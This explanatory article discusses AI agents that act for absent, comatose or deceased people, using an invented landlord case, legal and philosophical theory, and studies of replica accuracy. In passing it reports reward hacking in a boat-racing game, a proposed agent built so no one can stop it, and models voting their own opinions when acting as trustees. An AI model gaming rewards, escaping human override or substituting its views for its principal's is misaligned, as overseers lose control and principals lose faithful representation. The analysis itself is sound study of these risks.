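# AI agents that act for absent, incapacitated or deceased people

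## Kinds of AI agents that act for people who cannot supervise them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. It can write to people, fill in forms, and make bookings, purchases and payments. Most agents work for someone who can check the results and complain, but some work for a person who cannot, because that person is away, has lost mental capacity or has died. These systems include chatbots that talk like a dead parent, software that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would choose, programs that vote for an absent member of a community, and agents that keep managing a person's money after they die.

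An invented case shows how an ordinary agent can end up acting for someone who cannot supervise it. Ana owns two rental flats and gives away part of the income. She sets up an agent that collects the rent, answers the tenants, orders repairs up to 800 euros, finds a reliable new tenant when a lease ends, and sends a tenth of the rent to clean-water charities every quarter. Her instructions fit on one page. For two years she skims the agent's weekly summary and occasionally overrules it. Then she has an accident and falls into a coma, and eight months later she dies. Through all of this, the agent keeps collecting rent and sending donations.

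Ana is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. After the accident, she is an *absent principal*, one who cannot supervise. Her agent is a *delegate* because it has the power to take actions in her name, such as paying or signing. Her page of instructions is a *directive*, which sets out in advance what the agent may, must and must not do. If her brother has the right to check, correct or stop the agent in her place, he is its *overseer*. An institution such as a court can also be an overseer. If Ana had wanted a system that answers her friends as she would, she would have needed a *replica*, an AI system built to speak or decide as one particular person would. A *griefbot* is a replica of a dead person with which bereaved people converse.

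### What a supervising principal supplies

While Ana was well, she probably helped the agent more than she noticed. She found mistakes by reading the summaries, and she reversed decisions she disliked. The agent could also ask her about anything her page did not cover.

Lawyers and economists have long studied the relationship between human principals and human agents, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies their work to AI. One difficulty is that the agent knows more about what it has done than the principal does, and close monitoring is expensive, especially when the task is complex or the results are hard to measure. The common law therefore imposes a duty to report, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to have. Another difficulty is defining the agent's authority, because instructions are nearly always open to interpretation.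 The law requires the agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to go back and ask. According to Kolt, an agent's authority is never fully settled at the start, and the principal and agent continue to work it out between them.

All of this depends on someone reading the agent's reports and correcting its mistakes. Kolt also takes a remedy from AI research, which is to build "humble" agents that are uncertain about their principal's goals and therefore more likely to seek clarification, but this depends on someone being able to answer. An agent that asks in the ninth week of the coma whether to replace the boiler will get no answer.

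*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that adapt to a single user and describes the adaptation as a loop. The agent estimates the user's preferences, p̂, from the data it holds about her. It then chooses an action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*, *h*, p̂), where *s* is the current situation and *h* is the agent's internal state, including what it has retrieved from memory. The outcome and the user's reaction become new data, which the agent uses to update p̂. Her reaction may be explicit, such as a correction or a rating, or implicit, such as how quickly she replies.

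After Ana falls into a coma, the loop can continue without her, because tenants' messages and contractors' offers can still feed into the estimate. An agent that treats the absence of complaints as approval would record her as fully satisfied for eight months.

### Instructions as an incomplete contract

Ten pages from Ana instead of one would still not have been enough, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why. The paper compares giving an AI system its goal to writing a contract. The ideal would be a "complete contingent contract", which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world and so aligns the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's objective. In practice nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, thinking and drafting take effort, and some of what matters is impossible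 to describe or verify well enough to enforce.

Engineers face the same obstacles when they write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

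They discuss designers and reward functions. Ana wrote plain sentences, but the gaps in her page have the same causes. The page doesn't cover a tenant who loses her job and falls two months behind on rent, because Ana never thought of that. She also asked for "reliable" tenants without being able to define the word, though she could recognize such a tenant on sight.

Parties to a contract may leave other gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later, and plan either to renegotiate or to have a third party, such as a court, fill them in. Renegotiation requires Ana to take part, but a third party can fill a gap in her absence if someone has given it the power to decide.

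Economic theory also helps answer who that should be. When a contract does not settle a matter, someone must have the authority to decide it, and the parties' joint value is highest when that is the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that value most. With a human manager, this can mean selling him the business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the true human utility function, a complete and correct account of what people value. This is hardly a solution for Ana's agent, because it lacks an account of what Ana values.

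Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later placed in its path, a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breakage knocks it over. A human mover with an equally short contract walks around the vase, because she knows that if she broke it she would lose money or reputation, or at least be embarrassed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need similar access to outside norms. A fixed list of values would not be enough, because the right choice depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, for example, perhaps the robot should knock the vase over.

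Outside norms are only a partial guide when the principal is absent. They can show the agent how a decent landlord treats a tenant in arrears, but Ana may have been more lenient than that, or stricter. Under *substituted judgment*, the rule that whoever decides for another should choose as that person would have chosen, the agent should do what Ana would have done, even if most landlords would do something else. Custom is a sensible fallback when nobody knows what she would have wanted, but an agent that always relied on it would be managing the flats as a typical owner would, without regard to Ana's own wishes.

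### Temporary absence, lost capacity and death

Suppose Ana had merely gone trekking for three weeks without a phone. The agent could not ask her questions, and she could not veto its actions, so it would have to make any urgent decision without her. But when she came back, she would read the log and object to any mistakes, which would limit how long they lasted and give the agent new evidence of what she wants. The main danger is that the agent would do something she could not undo on her return, such as signing a long lease with the wrong tenant.

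In the coma, Ana is alive and bad decisions can still harm her, especially since the rent may be paying for her care. She cannot judge those decisions and may never be able to again. Other people have to correct them in her name, without being able to count on her returning to check their work. They also cannot treat her as gone, because she might recover. Some forms of lost capacity are less clear-cut than a coma. A person with dementia may express many wishes, some of which conflict with what she wrote when she was well.

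After death, the principal can no longer correct the agent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes an agent acting for someone "who can never again be consulted". Old letters may still turn up, but Ana will produce no new evidence of her wishes, and her directive stays the same while charities merge and rental law changes. Her own care no longer depends on the money, but her heirs and tenants still have a stake in it. An unfinished contract can be completed by renegotiation or by a third party. Renegotiation was only on hold during the trek and became doubtful during the coma. After Ana's death, only completion by a third party remains possible.

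### Griefbots, generative clones and generative ghosts

Ana's agent acts for her without pretending to be her, whereas many systems in this field only imitate a person. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) gives an early overview of these systems. It defines griefbots as chatbots that let the bereaved "converse" with someone who has died, typically made by a third party after the death from text the person left behind. Many can only repeat that text. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Fredbot", for instance, answers questions with exact quotations from his late father's papers.

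A *generative clone* is an agent that mimics a living person to act on that person's behalf. For example, a busy professional might have one answer her less important email in her style. A *generative ghost* is a generative clone that represents a dead person. It produces new content in character, so it can comment on events after the person's death, and it may also carry out complex tasks.

Other papers use these terms more loosely. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) lists griefbots, deadbots and generative ghosts as names for the same thing, and *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025) also equates griefbots with generative ghosts. This does little harm as long as one distinguishes systems that only talk from those that can act.

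Morris and Brubaker describe seven design dimensions for generative ghosts, five of which bear on oversight. *Provenance* means who made or authorised the ghost. Someone who makes her own ghost can attach a directive and name an overseer. By contrast, in January 2024 a fan released an unauthorised comedy special that imitated George Carlin, who had died in 2008. The special greatly distressed Carlin's daughter. The *deployment timeline* concerns whether the system starts work before or after the death. If Ana had used a clone for her email while she was well, she could have tuned it herself, which would be impossible with a system that started after her death.

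*Cutoff date* is the choice between a static ghost and an evolving one. A ghost of a dead child may stay a child or may "age" with the family. An evolving ghost can become very different from the person it represents, which leaves an overseer with less and less to compare it with. *Multiplicity* is the number of ghosts representing one person. A person might want one for her family and another for her colleagues, to keep some matters private, or several relatives might each build their own. Anyone who wants to correct or stop these ghosts must first find them all.

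The *anthropomorphism paradigm* is whether the system speaks as the dead person or as a representation of them. Speaking as the person can mislead outsiders who might otherwise report a problem. In 2024 a Polish radio station broadcast an interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died more than a decade earlier, without revealing that an AI system was playing her part. The remaining two dimensions, *embodiment* (whether the system is a robot, an avatar or a plain chatbot) and *representee type* (whether it represents a person or, say, a family pet), matter less for oversight.

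None of the seven describes how much a ghost may do. Morris and Brubaker discuss that separately, as something people should settle when they plan for the end of life. They should decide whether the ghost may go on doing paid work in their profession after they die, represent them in a dispute over the estate, or help manage a trust or a donor-advised fund, which is an account set aside for charitable gifts. They should also decide whether doctors may consult it while they are alive but incapacitated. For supervision, these powers probably matter more than the likeness, since Ana's delegate could empty her account without having a voice or face.

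### What is in use in 2026

Most griefbots only converse. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes a growing number of start-ups in Asia, Europe and North America, along with people who prompt a general chatbot to play a dead relative. Project December, which dates from 2020, builds its imitation from a customer's description and samples of text. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) says HereAfter AI lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (October 2026) reported that the market was still growing.

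Some of the best-known cases involve even less autonomy than a chatbot. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona, an avatar of Chris Pelkey forgave the man who had shot him dead more than three years earlier. Pelkey's sister wrote the avatar's statement because the family did not trust generative AI to write it.

Delegates are also widely used by principals who are present. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Some ask for confirmation before risky steps such as payments, and five let the user watch critical actions live. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four others, which run autonomously, have none. The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not testing, so a missing entry may mean only that a company did not describe the feature.

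These safeguards assume that the user is at the screen. Ana is in a coma, so a request to approve a payment waits indefinitely or, if she has switched such requests off, never appears. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy on five levels according to the user's role. Even at the top level, where the agent is fully autonomous, the user is still an observer, so no level describes Ana's situation. The stakes are also rising. Barrett and Olinger (2026) report in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* that agents are gaining the power to move money and that experts want limits and oversight.

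A delegate designed from the start to outlive its principal is still a proposal. In the protocol that Hu and Long describe, a living person signs an "agentic will". Once witnesses have verified her death, an agent starts up on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The agent has its own funds and memories. No relative, court or company can override it, and only a procedure that she agreed to in advance can end it. Hu and Long call the project speculative design. Visitors to their website draft such wills and rehearse them in simulation, but no will takes effect. Hu and Long point to existing agents that hold their own wallets, pay for their own computing and run with no human able to stop them. Griefbots, by comparison, disappear when someone stops paying for the server.

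### The questions that absence raises

*Fidelity* is the closeness of an agent's statements and choices to those its principal made or would have made. Ana's agent could follow the page she wrote, the pattern of her choices in the two years when she overruled it, or what she would have wanted had she foreseen the coma. These standards can conflict, so fidelity means little until someone has picked one.

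It is hard to tell whether an agent's answers are right when the person best placed to judge them is gone. Even a healthy Ana would have been an imperfect standard, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. An agent that passed every test in its first year may also *drift*, gradually moving away from its directive or tested starting point without anyone authorising the change.

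Someone may also need the power to intervene. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused. Hu and Long recall the story because nobody could refuse in this way with the kind of executor they designed. Should anyone hold that power over Ana's agent, and if so, should it be her brother, her heirs, a court or the company that runs the software?

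## Writing down what the person wants

After Ana's death, her brother could ask why the agent should go on sending a tenth of the rent to clean-water charities. She will never find out whether the money arrived, and he may need it. While she was in a coma, the answer was simple, because bad decisions could still hurt her. It is harder to explain how anyone can owe something to a person who no longer exists. The explanation affects how closely the agent should follow her wishes when they conflict with the interests of living people.

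### Whether the dead can still have interests

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1970s that harming people means setting back their interests, and that this can happen without their knowledge. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) breaks this kind of argument into two steps. The first is that an event can be bad for someone even if it never affects her experience. Thomas Nagel's example is a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. This seems to be a misfortune for him even if he never suffers from it. The second step is that if harm does not require experience, events after a person's death can harm her too.

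An objection to the second step goes back to Epicurus. The betrayed man exists while his friends mock him, but when someone breaks a promise made to a dead woman, she no longer exists to be harmed. George Pitcher replied in 1984 that the victim is the person who was once alive, whom he called the "ante-mortem person". *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), which criticizes his view, recounts his main example. The philosopher George Berkeley's son died at fourteen. Suppose a genetic condition had made the early death inevitable. Berkeley would then have had the misfortune of a son who was going to die young, whether or not he knew it, and even if he had died first.

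Pitcher denied that this means later events change the past, and Heathwood defends him with the case of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, today's cigarette turns out not to have been her last, although the later one did not alter the past. In the same way, if Ana's agent diverts her donations after she dies, the wish she had while alive turns out to have been a frustrated one.

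Ernest Partridge disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". He held that an interest exists only while someone has it, so Ana's interest in clean water ends when she dies. Derek Parfit noted in reply that only some desires depend on our continuing to have them. Ana may want coffee at four o'clock only if she still feels like it then, but her wish that children have clean water doesn't depend on her still having that wish later.

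The 2017 essay adds that on Pitcher's view no life would ever be complete. If an author's masterwork were destroyed after his death, rediscovered two centuries later and forgotten again after a thousand years, his life would be bad, then good, then bad. Pitcher's defenders can answer that the value of the life never changes, only other people's knowledge of it. It is still odd to think that nobody can yet know how well Ana's life went because a charity may collapse in 2300.

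In both Partridge's view and the essay's, one can *wrong* the dead without harming them. The essay compares harming someone to kicking them, which requires them to be there, and wronging someone to remembering them, which does not. Breaking a promise to Ana would therefore be wrong even if it did nothing to her. Other philosophers, such as James Stacey Taylor, think the dead can be neither harmed nor wronged.

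Another possibility is that only the living have a stake. Partridge explained the duty to respect wills this way. Alfred Nobel endowed his prizes because he expected later generations to honour his will, and they have a reason to honour it because they want their own wills honoured. If people ignored wills whenever it suited them, nobody could plan beyond their own death. Ana benefited from this practice while she was alive because she could count on her donations continuing.

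This account does not easily explain what is wrong with a breach that nobody would discover. If the agent quietly diverted one donation in fifty, public confidence in wills would be unharmed, yet the agent would still seem to have betrayed Ana. The account more easily explains why the living may limit what the dead can demand. An agent's designer does not have to settle the whole dispute, because nearly every position supports following Ana's wishes by default. The positions differ mainly on how much weight those wishes should have against the needs of living people, and for how long.

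### Four targets of fidelity

Following Ana's wishes can mean at least four things, which lead to different decisions when circumstances change. Suppose her page of instructions names Clearwell, a fictional charity that drills village wells, as her favourite. In the third month of her coma, Clearwell stops drilling and starts lobbying governments about water law instead. Her next donation is due in two weeks.

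If the agent follows Ana's *literal instructions*, it pays Clearwell, because the instructions name Clearwell. Anyone can check that it did, which is an advantage when the principal is absent. But Ana probably chose Clearwell because of the wells.

The agent could instead aim at her *predicted choice*, what she would actually do if she woke up and heard the news. Twice before, when a charity disappointed her, she moved the money to a small water charity where her friend Marta works, so the best prediction is that she would do so again. Xu and colleagues note that explicit preferences are informative but sparse, so personalised agents often rely on preferences inferred from behaviour. This makes prediction tempting to engineers. But an accurate prediction also reproduces habits she might not defend, such as favouring a friend's employer.

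A third target is the *values behind her past choices*. Ana once wrote in a note to the agent that she gave to Clearwell so that children would stop getting sick. That suggests finding another charity that drills wells. But her donations also fit other values, such as a preference for small organisations or a particular region, and each would lead to a different recipient.

Finally, the agent could aim at what Ana would want if she were *better informed*. Yudkowsky (2004) developed this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI acting for all of humanity, but he began with an example about one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Suppose a new study, which Ana never saw, finds that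 many village wells break down within a few years and that chlorine treatment protects more children for the same money. Her volition would then probably favour a chlorine charity over any that drills wells.

The money could therefore go to Clearwell, Marta's charity, another well-driller or a chlorine programme, and the agent could defend each choice as faithful to Ana.

Besides correcting factual mistakes, Yudkowsky's full proposal asks what people would want if they had thought for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Similarly, if Ana wished she were less swayed by friendship, her volition would count against Marta's charity.

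He gives three rough measures of how far to trust such reasoning. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Choosing box B is a short-distance extrapolation, because Fred would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. At a long distance, Fred would find the result incomprehensible.

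Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that if the friend hears the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. Ana cannot disagree, so her agent lacks this check on bad extrapolations, which is a reason for it to extrapolate very little. Yudkowsky also thinks that an extrapolated wish should count more strongly as a warning against an action than as a reason for a specific one, and that an AI should stop and call a programmer when the result is too uncertain. This suggests that Ana's agent could hold the donation and show the study to her brother, but should not choose the chlorine charity by itself.

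### Copying her preferences or serving her interests

Political theorists have long argued over a similar choice, whether a representative should be a "delegate" who votes as the constituents would or a "trustee" who follows his own judgment of what is best for them. (Ana's agent is a delegate in the sense that it can act in her name, but it could play either role.) In 1774 Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment". James Madison warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

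In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in the two roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters with varied incomes, religions and party loyalties. The models voted on these people's behalf on two kinds of policy. Some were contested, such as immigration and universal healthcare. Others concerned five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoridated water and vaccination. Each proposal also appeared in a second version, worded so that a "yes" to it meant a "no" to the first.

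The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. As delegates, they predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used a score *u* for each of six five-year periods:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

With α close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and with a small α it hardly counts. A simpler version used just one short-term and one long-term score. If *w* is the weight on the long term, the total is:

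U(w) = (1 − w) · u_short + w · u_long

In both versions the trustee voted "yes" if passing the proposal had the higher total. For example, a Claude model acting as the delegate of Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents, predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. For the trustee vote, the model gave "yes" a short-term score of 55 and a long-term score of 70, and "no" scores of 75 and 50. The totals are 55 + 15*w* for "yes" and 75 − 25*w* for "no", so the trustee votes "yes", against Maria's predicted preference, when *w* is above one half.

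Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion, without any voter in mind. On contested policies, trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term matched that opinion more often than delegate votes did. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, and 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. The change varied widely between groups of voters. Agreement rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republicans but fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

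On the subjects with expert consensus, trustee votes generally moved closer to the experts' view. For example, agreement rose from 68% to 87% for Republicans. GPT-4o mini was an exception, mainly because its answers on modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

The gain is hard to interpret because the models' own opinions already matched the experts' nearly every time. A pull towards the model's own opinion could have produced both results, since it would look like good judgment where the model is right and like bias where people reasonably differ. Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could ask them whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or whether they approved of the trustee's votes. The four models are also old, but the two larger ones showed wider gaps between the roles, so there is little reason to assume that greater capability removes the problem.

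A trustee agent asked to choose a charity in Ana's long-term interest might likewise choose the one its underlying model is biased toward. If thousands of absent people relied on the same model, their money could go to the same few causes even though none of them chose that outcome. Fulay and colleagues worry about this kind of concentration of power among model providers, and think users should at least know when a system is acting as a trustee.

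The trustee role also changes when the principal dies. While Ana is in a coma, an agent can still protect her welfare, and might reasonably cut her donations to pay for better care even though her page does not mention it. After her death, there are no future five-year periods of well-being to score. Any interests she still has lie in what she wanted for other people and for the world, so a trustee would have to serve her values instead of her welfare.

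### Frozen and evolving values

A directive records Ana's wishes only as they were on the day she signed it. If she had lived another ten years, she might have changed her mind about many things, and an agent could try to work out how.

Heathwood discusses Richard Brandt's puzzle about old wishes. Brandt's six-year-old son decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. It seems absurd to take this wish into account when planning the son's life, and if he no longer wants the ride at fifty, he loses nothing by missing it. One explanation is that a wish counts only if the person still has it when the time comes. But then no wish about what happens after death would count, since the dead no longer wish for anything.

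Another explanation is that the son changed his mind, which the dead have not done. Heathwood objects that we could ignore the old wish even if the son had lost it through a blow to the head. That case is uncomfortably close to Ana's accident, but the son at fifty has new preferences that the old wish would override. Ana, in her coma, has formed none, so her old wishes are a better guide than his.

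A frozen directive also has a practical advantage, since nobody can get round it by insisting that Ana would have changed her mind. But it may rest on facts that are no longer true, as with Clearwell.

Letting the values evolve would probably not fix this, because the agent has nothing new from Ana to learn from. Each revision would be a guess, and later revisions would build on it. The voting experiment gives some reason to expect the guesses to lean towards the model's own opinions. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* recommends that a replica should not evolve beyond limits the person set while alive. It also points out that no design can account for how the experience of dying might have changed someone's outlook. No record of Chris Pelkey's earlier life could show such a change, so the avatar that forgave his killer may not have matched what he would have said.

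A reasonable compromise is for the agent to keep Ana's values fixed while updating its factual beliefs. It would keep trying to prevent children from falling ill, but would learn which charities still exist and what they do. Values and facts are not always easy to separate. For example, whether lobbying for better water law counts as providing clean water depends partly on evidence about lobbying and partly on what Ana cared about. She can help by writing down her conditions, such as giving Clearwell money only while it drills wells.

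### Limits on control by the dead

Even a perfectly faithful agent may cause problems if it runs for long enough. Human executors eventually finish the job, resign or die, but an agent like the one Hu and Long propose might never stop. Ana cannot hear new arguments or see who is worse off because of her wishes. If many people left such agents behind, a growing share of housing and money would be under instructions that no living person could revise.

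The common law has limited this kind of control for centuries through the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, the rule makes a future interest in property valid only if it is certain to vest (become someone's settled right) or fail within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the owner created it. Ana could leave her flats to those of her brother's children who reach 21, because it will be known which of them did within 21 years of his death. She could not leave the flats to the first of his descendants to become a doctor, because that might not happen for three hundred years.

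Many jurisdictions have relaxed the rule, and some American states have abolished it. Charitable trusts can generally last indefinitely, although courts may redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical. The rule concerns rights in property, so it would not by itself stop software from running. But the reason for the rule applies at least as strongly to an agent that makes new decisions every week as to a will that distributes property once.

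A short limit would also rule out some worthwhile plans, since long-lasting instructions can do a great deal of good, as with the Nobel Prizes. How strict the limit should be depends partly on the dispute about posthumous interests. On Pitcher's view, a wish does not obviously lose its force with age, because the person who had it is equally in the past whether she died last year or three centuries ago. If the duty to follow a wish exists for the sake of the living, it can weaken once nobody alive has much reason to rely on it. If Ana chooses the end date herself, she avoids part of the conflict, because stopping the agent on that date is also what she wanted.

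### A directive for Ana

People already write advance directives for medical treatment, and they can write similar ones for an AI agent. A directive should state the *scope* of the agent's work, so that the agent does not assume it may do anything the directive leaves out. *Prohibitions* rule out actions even when they seem beneficial, and *priorities* determine what the agent should drop when it cannot do everything. *Spending limits* cap the damage from a single mistake.

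The directive also needs a *named overseer*, preferably with a substitute, and a *rule for unforeseen cases*. *Review dates* let the principal correct the text while she still can, and an *end date* prevents the agent from running indefinitely. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* would likewise let heirs or executors revise, pause or permanently retire a replica. Separating these powers is safer for a delegate, because an heir who can rewrite the purpose of Ana's donations can also abolish them.

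Suppose that Ana had rewritten her page a month before the accident:

1. Manage my two flats and my giving. Do nothing else in my name.
2. Never sell or mortgage a flat. Never evict a tenant without my brother's written consent. Never write to anyone as though you were me.
3. If money runs short, pay for my care first, then repairs, then giving.
4. Spend up to 800 euros on a repair. Each quarter, give a tenth of the rent to stop children falling ill from dirty water. Give it to Clearwell while Clearwell drills wells.
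5. My brother may check, correct or stop you. If he cannot, my notary may.
6. If this page does not settle something, ask my brother. Until he answers, do only what can be undone.
7. I will review this page every January. If I can't, my brother may update names and amounts, but not purposes.
8. Stop when my executor takes over, and no later than one year after my death.

This version handles the Clearwell case much better. The agent stops the payments when the drilling stops, and it knows what the money is for. It still has to choose between another well-driller and the chlorine programme, so it asks her brother and keeps the donation in the account until he replies.

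Under that waiting rule, Ana's brother can stop the donations by not answering. He also has a reason to, because he is her heir and any money left in the account may eventually be his. Ana could have named a backup charity or had the decision pass to her notary after a month, but she trusted her brother and did not think of it.

The order of priorities is also too strict, because it puts even a small comfort for Ana ahead of a large benefit to the tenants. If a clinic offers her a private room that would use up all the rent, the agent must pay for it before repairing a leaking roof or giving anything away. She may have meant to put only the care she needed first.

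Then the boiler breaks in January, and replacing it costs 2,400 euros. That is three times the repair limit, and the agent cannot undo the purchase, so it asks her brother, who is travelling and does not reply. It is unclear from the page whether three days of silence means he "cannot" act and the notary should step in. If the pipes freeze while the agent waits, that cannot be undone either.

The new eight-line page also doesn't cover how to handle the tenant who is behind on rent. The agent may not evict her without consent, but the page has no instructions on whether to waive the debt, agree to instalments or insist on full payment. The best evidence of what Ana would want is how she treated late payers while she was supervising the agent.

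## Building a model of one person and testing it

In the two years before her accident, Ana dealt with late rent five times. Three times she agreed to instalments, once she wrote off a month, and once she insisted on full payment. A replica uses records like these to predict what she would do in a new case, such as that of the tenant who is now two months behind. Researchers usually call a replica of a living person a *digital twin*. Several companies already sell them, but it is much harder to show that a replica's answers reflect Ana in particular and not landlords in general.

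### From records to a replica

Every method starts with records of the person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used existing answers from a long-running survey of German households. Other researchers have started from Facebook posts or recorded video calls.

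Ana's archive would contain messages to tenants, bank transfers and her notes to the agent. The transfers show what she did but not why. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) points out that even a transcript of everything a person ever said would be incomplete, because it leaves out tone of voice and unspoken thoughts, and people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. For the weeks when Ana only skimmed the summary, her log shows what the agent decided, which is poor evidence of what she would have decided herself.

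The simplest way to use the records is a *written profile*. The engineer puts information about Ana into the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers, and leaves the model unchanged. Anyone can read the profile and correct it. It can consist of her raw answers or a summary, but summaries often leave out useful details. A summary of Ana might describe her as "fair but firm" and omit the instalment plan that most resembles the present case. In the tests by Toubia and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini was 71.72% accurate with people's full answers and 68.02% with summaries. Kinzinger and Hartmann found a larger gap for their most accurate model, Gemma 4, which scored 78.8% with raw questions and answers and 70.3% with a narrative summary. The summary was slightly better, however, for predicting which people would score higher than others.

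If the archive is too long for a prompt, the engineer can add *retrieval*. For each new question, the system searches the archive and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This preserves Ana's exact words and lets an overseer see which records the model received. But the search can miss relevant passages. A search for "arrears" might not find the message in which she told a tenant to pay when he could. When the archive has nothing relevant, the model either reports this or guesses from what it has learned about people in general, and the guess may sound as confident as a well-supported answer.

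*Fine-tuning* means training the model further on Ana's own texts, adjusting its internal parameters until it becomes better at predicting her next word. The model can pick up habits of phrasing that nobody would think to put in a profile. But nobody can easily trace an answer back to a particular message, and correcting a mistake may require more training. Fine-tuning also needs plenty of text. Toubia and colleagues tried a version of it with 500 training samples, and its accuracy was 69.61%, lower than that of the ordinary prompt.

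A newer method, *steering*, acts on the model while it runs. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If *h* is the list at one layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where *v* is a list of numbers meant to capture the person's manner and α sets how strongly to apply it. This takes up no space in the prompt, but an overseer cannot read *v* as she could read a profile. It may also fail without anyone noticing. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, made such vectors for 710 people and found that only 0.4% of their strength was specific to the individual. After retraining, the vectors were more personal, but a person's own vector still predicted their speech no better than no vector at all.

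Engineers can combine these methods, and each may help with a different part of the likeness. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides likeness into what a person says (opinions, memories and reasoning) and how they say it (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). It gave models someone's past posts or messages, or the background of a character in a novel, and asked which of four replies that person or character had given. GPT-5 chose correctly 71.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On a subset of the questions, the majority vote of human judges was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 60%. Models did best on vocabulary and opinions. They did worst on tone and on recalling facts from the person's past, and for Ana's delegate the poor recall matters far more.

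### Accuracy, consistency and correlation

Suppose *n* people answer a question and a replica of each answers it too. If *yᵢ* is the answer of person *i* and *ŷᵢ* is the answer of their replica, the usual measure of accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − [(1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|] / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

The part in square brackets is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the replica's answers and the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a replica that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For yes-or-no questions, the formula gives the share of answers that match.

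A score of 100% is an unreasonable target, because people contradict themselves. Researchers therefore measure *test-retest consistency*, how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Toubia and colleagues kept 88 questions out of the profiles and asked people to answer them again at least two weeks later. Scored with the same formula, people's second answers were 81.72% accurate as predictions of their first. Dividing the replicas' accuracy by this figure gives

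normalised accuracy = 71.72 / 81.72 ≈ 0.88

The paper reports the ratio as 87.67%. Dividing 71.72 by 0.8767 implies a benchmark of about 81.8%, which is close enough to the stated benchmark.

A replica that is 88% as accurate as the person sounds impressive, but random guessing was already 59.17% accurate on these questions. Divided by the same benchmark, guessing would score 72%. A fairer comparison starts from guessing instead of zero:

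(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 12.55 / 22.55 ≈ 0.56

So the replicas covered a little over half the distance between guessing and human consistency.

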